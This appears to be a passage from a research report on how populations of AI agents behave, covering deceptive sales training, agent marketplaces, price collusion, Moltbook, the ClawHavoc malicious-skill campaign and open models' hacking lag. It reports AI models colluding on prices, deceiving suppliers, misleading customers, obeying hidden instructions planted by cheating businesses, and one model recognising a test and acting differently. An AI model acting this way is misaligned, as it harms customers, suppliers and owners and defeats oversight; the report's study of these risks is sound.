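Misconduct rose in nine of the ten cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

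The increases look larger as percentages because the starting figures are small. El and Zou's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, a rise from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains in success with rises in misconduct from different training runs. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run with that sales gain.

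The results show that training for success can bring some misconduct with it, but not that the misconduct made the models succeed. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned an even chance of winning into a certain win, this would account for less than 0.2 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. By the same calculation, disinformation accounts for at most about 1.6 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. Most of the gain in both cases must have come from something else, unless GPT-4o missed a great deal of deception. People who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with 88.

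Two of the cases in the table also show that success and dishonesty do not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

The critics' argument depends on unrestrained agents having an advantage over restrained ones. If most of the advantage comes from better writing, a company could train its model to sell, filter out the false claims, and lose few sales. But the false claims did not put these audiences off either, so a company that cared only about sales would have had no reason to filter them.

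El and Zou checked whether the sales training worked on people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times (56%), close to the result with the simulated audience. The participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, whereas real customers also receive the goods and may complain or leave a bad review when they find that the case is not silicone.

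The findings about misconduct were weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, instead of by a short biography. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

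El and Zou also tried to train a closed model, GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's system rejected the election job because of its political content, but nobody could stop them from training Qwen and Llama on the same task. They found no comparable restrictions on training for sales or social media, so OpenAI's control over its model affected only the election task.

### A market of agents

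In *Moloch's Bargain*, a customer reads two pitches and picks one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a more complete market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Customer agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor that met certain requirements, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid. A customer's benefit was the value of the purchase minus its price, with unsuitable purchases valued at zero.

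When the search function returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still better than an agent that picked the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

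Customer agents also took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third. In such a market, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices. This is some of the clearest experimental support for the critics' claim that restraint slows agents down and that faster agents win customers. A business whose agent waited twenty minutes for a person's approval would lose nearly every sale to one whose agent answered at once. But Bansal and colleagues did not test a business with human review, and a marketplace could remove the advantage of answering first by collecting offers for an hour before showing them to anyone.

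They also let some businesses cheat, using tricks that ranged from fake awards and invented reviews to hidden instructions telling customer agents to ignore every competitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used hidden instructions. GPT-4o is a closed model, so openness itself was not the cause. But people who run agents on their own laptops have to use small models, and these results suggest that such agents could be easy to cheat.

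The businesses and customers did not learn from earlier rounds. A real restaurant that claimed fake awards would get a bad reputation, and people would replace agents that kept paying it. The experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

### Collusion and cooperation

Zuckerberg's argument depends on agents competing with one another, but in several experiments they cooperated at their customers' expense. Economists study price competition with a game named after Joseph Bertrand. Several sellers offer identical goods that cost them the same, and customers buy from the cheapest. Any seller who charges more than cost can lose all its customers to a rival who charges a penny less, so prices should fall to cost.

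That changes if the sellers meet again and again. Suppose *n* sellers agree on a high price and share a total profit of 1 in each round, so each gets 1/*n*. One that undercuts the others by a penny takes nearly the whole profit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If the game continues to another round with probability *δ*, a seller who keeps to the agreement can expect (1/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. This is at least 1 when

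*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With three sellers, an agreement to collude can last if the chance of another round is at least 67%. With eight sellers, the chance must be at least 87.5%, and with a hundred, at least 99%. By this reasoning, having more independent sellers should make collusion harder.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents seemed to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices.

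Anthropic repeated the test in 2026 with newer models and between three and eight sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Matching alone does not prove collusion, because honest competitors with equal costs would also end up at the same price, though it would be close to cost. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but does not report how far above cost the prices stayed.

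All of Anthropic's sellers were Claude models. Copies of one model tend to choose alike, so eight of them may act more like one seller than the formula assumes. In another Anthropic test, the same tendency ruined cooperation among agents playing repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

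Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which models from different developers compete in one market. Each model runs a simulated vending machine for a year next to its competitors' machines. The July 2026 game included the open-weight model Kimi K3 alongside Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that the models could email one another under human names.

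*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how one price agreement in that game broke down. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. It then stood to make 64 cents on every bottle sold instead of 65 cents on a third of them. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 complained to Sol and matched the price, and Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The management gave the same noncommittal reply to every message and never intervened.

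The latest published games went differently. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September, the three models did not collude at all. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. The models ended with less money on average than when each ran a machine alone:

| Model | Alone | In competition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
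| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

One would expect some of that loss when three machines share a location, and customers may have gained from lower prices. Competition stopped the models from colluding to cheat their customers, but all three still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

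Four games are too few to show that models from different developers collude less than copies of one model, and the two companies used different rules. If later tests do show this, the number of owners would matter less than the variety of models they use, and ten thousand owners of one open model might offer less competition than three rival developers.

Selecting for wealth can also spread cooperation, at least when agents know how others have behaved. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents took turns giving each other resources, and the recipient gained twice what the giver gave up. The richer half then survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became far more generous than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. The Claude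 groups did better still when agents could give up resources to punish those who gave little. Selection worked the same way in every group, but the results varied between models and between runs of the same model.

### From simulations to large populations

Models may behave differently in a test than in real business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo version of Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper describing it. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed only small orders and came twelfth. A model that treats its suppliers as fictional may also be more willing to deceive them, so models could be more dishonest in these games than in real trade. They could also be less dishonest, if they behave better when they think someone is watching.

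Penalties for misconduct differ too. In the simple selection model discussed earlier, the outcome depends on whether the penalty is larger than the advantage misconduct brings. Several of these experiments had almost no penalty. Andon Labs' management ignored complaints, and El and Zou's audiences never found out that a claim was false. Such experiments can show what agents do when misconduct goes unpunished, which helps in understanding markets that nobody polices. They are weaker evidence about markets with refunds, reviews and courts.

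Andon Labs now runs a competition with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models invent businesses and try to make the most profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November with $1,000 apiece. All fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It was the most cautious competitor, spending little on advertising and refusing to accept some websites' terms of service, but three days is too short to tell whether caution increases profit. The businesses also sold different things, from funeral programmes to messages about Santa, so they hardly competed for the same customers.

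Multiplying these results is not a safe way to predict how a larger population of agents would behave. The pricing formula suggests that collusion gets harder as the number of independent sellers grows, and *Worse Together* suggests that useful coordination gets harder too. A large population might therefore be worse at both fixing prices and sharing a scarce resource. If most of its members ran on the same few models, they might instead all make the same decision at once, as Anthropic's agents did with the job queue. None of these experiments had enough agents, or enough variety among them, to show which effect would be stronger.

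Researchers also have not measured the growth advantage of unrestrained agents. El and Zou trained their models once, and Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations of a simple game. Measuring the advantage would take a market that lasts long enough for owners to copy the agents that make money and drop the ones that cause trouble. Few researchers could afford to run one. Running teams of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which would cost around $10,000 even at Kimi K3's price for input tokens.

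## Observations of AI agents interacting outside the laboratory

Starting in January 2026, thousands of people installed OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal agent. Many of these agents met on Moltbook, a social network meant only for agents. This was a little like the long-running market that few researchers could afford, and the agents had real, independent owners, which the laboratory experiments lacked. But outsiders could see only what the agents posted, and they rarely knew which model an agent ran on or whether its owner had told it what to write.

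### How OpenClaw and Moltbook worked

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. It runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp. The program carries out the AI model's commands with all the owner's access rights. One text file describes the agent's personality and another stores its memories. In *ASTELD*, Siyuan Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) put the number of monthly users above three million by late April 2026.

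OpenClaw is open-source software, but the model behind an OpenClaw agent may be closed. The first version ran on Anthropic's Claude. Later versions also work with OpenAI's and Google's closed models, or with a model on the owner's machine. Anthropic could cut off an agent that runs on Claude, but no developer could do this to an agent running on downloaded weights. In both cases the owner can rewrite the OpenClaw software.

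Many people rewrote OpenClaw, and Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives, including NanoClaw and PicoClaw. The critics' argument starts from such variation, but not all of the changes reduced restraint. Security, one of OpenClaw's weakest points, was among the things that derivatives changed most often.

OpenClaw can ask its owner to approve risky commands, but a Microsoft assessment that Li and colleagues cite found that most users let it approve whole types of action automatically. This fits the critics' expectation that owners will give up review to save time. It does not show whether the unreviewed agents then attracted more users or money.

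Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. An agent that joined woke at intervals of four hours or more, read recent posts, and decided whether to post or comment, a cycle called a heartbeat. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts were about machine consciousness, a religion based on crustaceans, and the obsolescence of humanity. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity."

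### How much the owners directed

Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found that Moltbook had left its database unsecured. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly under any agent's name.

Far fewer agents posted than registered. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) covers 179,062 agents over the 100 days to 6 May, and *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) covers 181,585 over nearly five months. Each figure is about an eighth of the number the site claimed.

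Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the heartbeat to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one that posts whenever its owner prompts it should not. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced:

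| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of 55,932 in the data. The method probably also misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes on schedule but posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that acts entirely on its own but posts at half its wake-ups would score 0.71 and count as unclear.

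Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown at the start of February could distort the scores further. If an agent posts every four hours and the shutdown causes one 44-hour gap among 30 intervals, its score is about 1.35, so the agent looks human-influenced unless the calculation excludes that gap.

Li treats the shutdown as the main test of the method. Every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, as one would expect if attentive owners were prompting them. But over the first three days, the autonomous share jumped to 47.9%. Li attributes this to agents that needed no manual reconfiguration, which conflicts with every owner having had to reconnect by hand. The method gives good reason to doubt that most of Moltbook ran by itself, but 15.3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of agents that did.

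Li's history of the most famous posts is more convincing. Li traced six themes that had attracted attention, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The phrase "my human", which many readers found eerie, came from the site's instructions to agents. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li attributes the fall to owners who did not come back, but people may instead have grown tired of the joke.

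### Coexistence

The agents on Moltbook wrote a great deal but had few conversations. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days. Half of the posts that received any comments got their first within about 34 seconds, but most comments replied to the post itself rather than to other comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also describes shallow, formulaic exchanges in the site's first three and a half days.

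The agents also did not form much of a society over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly changed through contact with one another and that none kept a leading position for long. The title of *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, which refers to how communities came to write differently, also suggests that agents adapted little to one another.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that after receiving many upvotes, agents posted more and their posts moved away from the personalities their owners had given them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that feedback did not make agents better at winning approval. Both can be true, since an agent may post more without learning what its audience likes. The critics' selection argument also requires owners to copy popular agents and abandon unpopular ones, but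 neither study tracked whether they did.

Open conflict was rare too. Agents in *MoltNet* objected when others broke a community's norms, and hostile posts attracted more hostility in the same thread, but the agents usually disengaged instead of escalating. Brach and colleagues' emotion classifier labeled anger as the main emotion in only 63 of about 232,000 posts. This may be due more to the models' training in politeness than to any balance among the agents. Early security researchers were still concerned, and *Form Without Function* (2026) notes that one team rated the site a critical risk because of bot networks and attempts at manipulation.

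The clearest coordination came from people. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator was running a script. Their comments were also more varied than those of ordinary agents, so anyone judging independence by the variety of the writing would have thought these accounts unusually independent.

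### Comparison with people

Brach and colleagues show why studies of Moltbook need a comparison group. They trained one copy of a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, on the site's posts and another on the same amount of human writing from Reddit. The model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37% to 19% after training on Moltbook and to 21% after training on Reddit. Without the Reddit result, the Moltbook result would have looked like evidence that agents' writing is especially harmful to learn from.

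Studies of behaviour also usually compare agents with Reddit users. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that communities on Moltbook were more alike than communities on Reddit, and that their members answered one another less. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* compared 13.5 million posts and comments from Moltbook with 10 million from Reddit, and found that the agents' output stayed repetitive for months. Some agents avoided this, often ones whose owners had let them explore. But the researchers had picked agents by how novel their writing was, so they could not tell whether letting them explore caused the novelty.

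Even a comparison with Reddit leaves several possible explanations. The sites differ in age, rules and how they rank posts, as well as in who writes on them. Agents might repeat themselves because they run on similar models, because their owners write similar instructions, or because they read one another's posts. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same agents alone and together, or put different models on the same site with the same instructions.

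For the dispute over open release, the most serious gap in this evidence is that outsiders generally do not know which models the agents ran on, so no one can use these studies to compare agents on open-weight models with agents on closed ones. Moltbook might have looked the same if every agent had run on Claude, which is a closed model.

### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw's owners could add abilities to their agents by installing "skills", packages of instructions and code, from a marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone whose account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was at least a week old could publish a skill. In late January 2026 the company Koi Security began auditing the marketplace and found that 341 of 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious. It called the campaign ClawHavoc.

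Further investigation raised the total number of malicious skills to 1,184. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), they came from twelve publisher accounts, one of which published 677. The attackers chose names that resembled those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings so that the fakes ranked above the originals. Some skills displayed a false error message and prompted the owner to paste in a command, which installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that 91% of the malicious ones also contained instructions intended to make the agent help with the attack.

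On ClawHub, attackers could forge ratings for almost nothing, so the ratings led people to malicious skills. This undermined the process that supporters of openness expect, in which users share information about bad products and drop them. Automatic checks had trouble too. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a test of three scanning tools on 67,453 submissions. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by just one tool and only 0.69% by all three. Either each tool missed most of what the others caught, or many of the warnings were false. Blocking every skill that any tool flagged would make a marketplace safer in the first case but would mostly annoy honest programmers in the second.

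Openness also helped expose the campaign, because Koi Security could inspect the skills without asking permission. The company reported the campaign within days. Still, twelve accounts had made about one skill in eight unsafe, which supports the earlier point that a few reckless or hostile people can matter more than the total number of people.

A skill that steals passwords can work whether the agent runs on Claude or on a downloaded model, so open model weights did not cause this failure. The marketplace's operator could have checked publishers' identities without controlling anybody's model. It could also delete a bad skill from the site, though not from computers where people had already installed it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents under one organisation, agents whose owners have agreed on shared rules, and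 agents in open environments with no central authority. ClawHub had an operator who could have set stronger rules, but the existing ones were so weak that users were nearly in the third situation.

### Trading, shopping and software

Measurements this detailed are hard to find for agents that trade, shop or write software. Companies keep their sales records private, and a purchase an agent makes through its owner's account may look like one the owner made.

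Moltbook provides limited evidence of trading among agents. Brach and colleagues found that its cryptocurrency forums drew more comments per post than most, largely because of spam and self-promotion. Ning Li found that promotional posts rose to 28% of the total after the shutdown, perhaps because people with something to sell reconnected their agents first. So owners were competing for attention, but posts about trading do not show whether agents traded with one another or at what prices. The AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' real-money contest barely competed.

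Programming agents are in much heavier use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Numbers like this measure how much the agents worked, but not whether they helped or obstructed one another. Reid and colleagues point out that programmers can test results automatically and find mistakes quickly, so software may also be an unusually easy place for agents to coexist. On shopping, Reid and colleagues mostly discuss interactions between companies' agents that they expect to become common.

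The field evidence shows agents coexisting on Moltbook and people coordinating accounts on both Moltbook and ClawHub. It does not yet include measurements of competition between agents for customers.

### How many agents there could be

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Jason Li and Bye (2026) estimate that chips made worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. They count one continuously running session of a model as one agent. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. At 168 hours a week per agent and about 40 per employee, that is roughly 33 to 167 million agents running at once. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

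The amount of text each agent must keep in view makes a large difference. Long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, as the analysts at SemiAnalysis explain, and a full server can handle fewer agents. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI calculated how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could serve the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Dividing its results by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed it assumed users would accept, gives a rough number of simultaneous sessions:

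| Text the model reads per request | Tokens written per second | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

An agent that has to read a large program or a long email history belongs near the bottom of the table.

Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. If this pace continued, capacity would double every five and a half months.

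Demand may be growing even faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it was growing about tenfold a year, and expected shortages to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Most agents in a large crowd would then run on weaker models, and small models were often easy to cheat in the simulated markets.

Capacity also differs from the number of agents at work and the number of people in charge of them. By early September 2026, agents were using more tokens than people on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026). That comparison does not separate open-weight models from closed ones. Even a breakdown by model would give a poor estimate of the open-weight share worldwide, because OpenRouter's data omit people who use closed models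 through the developers' own services and people who run open models privately. The first omission makes the open share look too large, the second makes it look too small, and there is no good way to tell which error is bigger.

Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading laboratories, so many agents could run outside them. However, the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing faster than that of the industry as a whole in 2025.

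### Many agents, few models

Thousands of agents with thousands of owners can still depend on a handful of models. One measure of this concentration is the probability that two randomly chosen agents share a model. If a fraction *s*ᵢ of agents run on model *i*, the probability is the sum of the squares *s*ᵢ², and dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of models. With four models that have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the agents, the sum is 0.42 and the effective number is about 2.4. Adding more agents doesn't change this number if the shares stay the same.

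This weakens the hope that many agents will catch one another's mistakes. Suppose ten agents inspect a skill before their owners install it, and each model misses 20% of malicious skills. If the agents' mistakes are independent, all ten miss a malicious skill about once in ten million cases. If they all run on one model and always reach the same verdict, they all miss it 20% of the time. If they are spread over four models whose mistakes are independent, they all miss it 0.16% of the time, and adding more agents that run on the same four models does not lower that rate.

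Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. They vary because their owners give them different instructions and tools, and because a language model's output is partly random. But Anthropic's experiments showed that copies of one model often make the same choice, and models from different developers may share weaknesses if their training was similar. Calculating the effective number of models for Moltbook would require knowing which models its agents ran on.

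An attacker can exploit this similarity, because a hidden instruction that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on others. Moltbook let attackers put such an instruction in front of many agents at once. According to Ning Li, researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory found hidden instructions in 2.6% of the site's content. An attacker can also test an instruction on an open-weight model in private until it works, whereas testing on a closed model requires using the operator's service, where the operator may notice.

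Agents that run on different models can also fail together if they share other software. An OpenClaw flaw that researchers named ClawJacked let a malicious web page take control of an agent, whatever its model. Attackers also tampered with Axios, a programming library that OpenClaw installations used. The patch gap affects such flaws too. In late March 2026, more than 15,000 OpenClaw installations were still open to takeover through known flaws, according to Li and colleagues.

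## Tests of what open models can do and how far they trail closed ones

An attacker still had to turn a known flaw into a working attack to take over one of those unpatched OpenClaw installations. Downloaded models can now do some of that work. Both sides of the dispute care how much these models can do and how far they trail closed ones. Critics say open releases add to the danger, while Scott Alexander counts on the lag to provide a few months' warning.

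### Measuring the lag

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between them. If *S* is the best open score on day *t*, and *T*(*S*) is the day a closed model first reached *S*, then

lag = *t* − *T*(*S*).

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this to an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

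The lag therefore grows by a day every day until the next strong open release cuts it. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no other open model had overtaken K3 in between, the lag would have grown to 195 days and averaged 145. Open models therefore look closer when the lag is measured on release day than when it is averaged over time. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. An earlier version of its calculation gave three months.

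The measured lag also depends on the starting point. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### Estimates for hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimates that leading open models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

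The range comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others needing a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack without help. One cyber range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few cyber ranges, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

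The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, combines many tests on one scale. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the odds of success are

10^((ability − difficulty)/400).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 91% of the time when its ability is 400 points above the difficulty. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, then four months old, in hacking.

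Epoch AI also built a hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model on this index is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Most recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences.

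| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, on release day | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| | | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | Best at the time | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
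| Barry | Hacking, mostly exploits | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | New simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from developers' choice of tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of rewriting programs in other languages. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not for one they have never seen.

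Because closed models improve unevenly, a lag measured in months can understate how much weaker open models are. Epoch AI calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. In July, an open model could match Opus 4.6, and so count as four months behind, while being far weaker than Mythos Preview, which was only two months newer than Opus 4.6. AISI warned that its July figure could not predict when open models would make the same jump, which they did within months. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Open models had by then become much better at hacking, but AISI concluded in December that the lag had broadly held.

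Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. AISI estimated that a full run on a cyber range cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if V4-Pro can sometimes complete the task, but not if the task is beyond its ability.

### How Kimi K3 could be both close and far behind

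K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index, yet it did badly at developing exploits. Part of the reason is that general indexes include tests on which all strong models now do well. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
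| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs, private test (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Anyone who looked only at the mathematics and science scores would think the models nearly equal.

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version and the fix, and earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking complete control of it. AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder.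 K3 never took complete control on any task, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. The testers switched off the American models' safety filters to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them.

K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models finished six and seven times out of ten. Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability *p*, it completes all of them with probability *p*^32, which is about 10% when *p* is 93% and 66% when *p* is 98.7%. K3 may therefore have been only slightly less reliable at each step than the two closed models.

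The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved none of the problems in a harder set based on real software. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long tasks than to a lack of knowledge.

The Decoder suggests distillation as another possible reason. A model trained on a closed model's outputs would learn little about exploits if the closed model's safeguards blocked most of them, though it could still learn plenty of mathematics. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this without knowing what K3 was trained on.

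### GLM-5.3 narrows the gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than three weeks after K3's weights came out, and had trained it specifically to find security flaws. Baptista and Chen reported that it still trailed Mythos 5 in the company's own results, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. In a separate timed test of developing attacks, Mythos 5 solved 181 tasks within two hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 in the same time and only 130 when it was given six hours.

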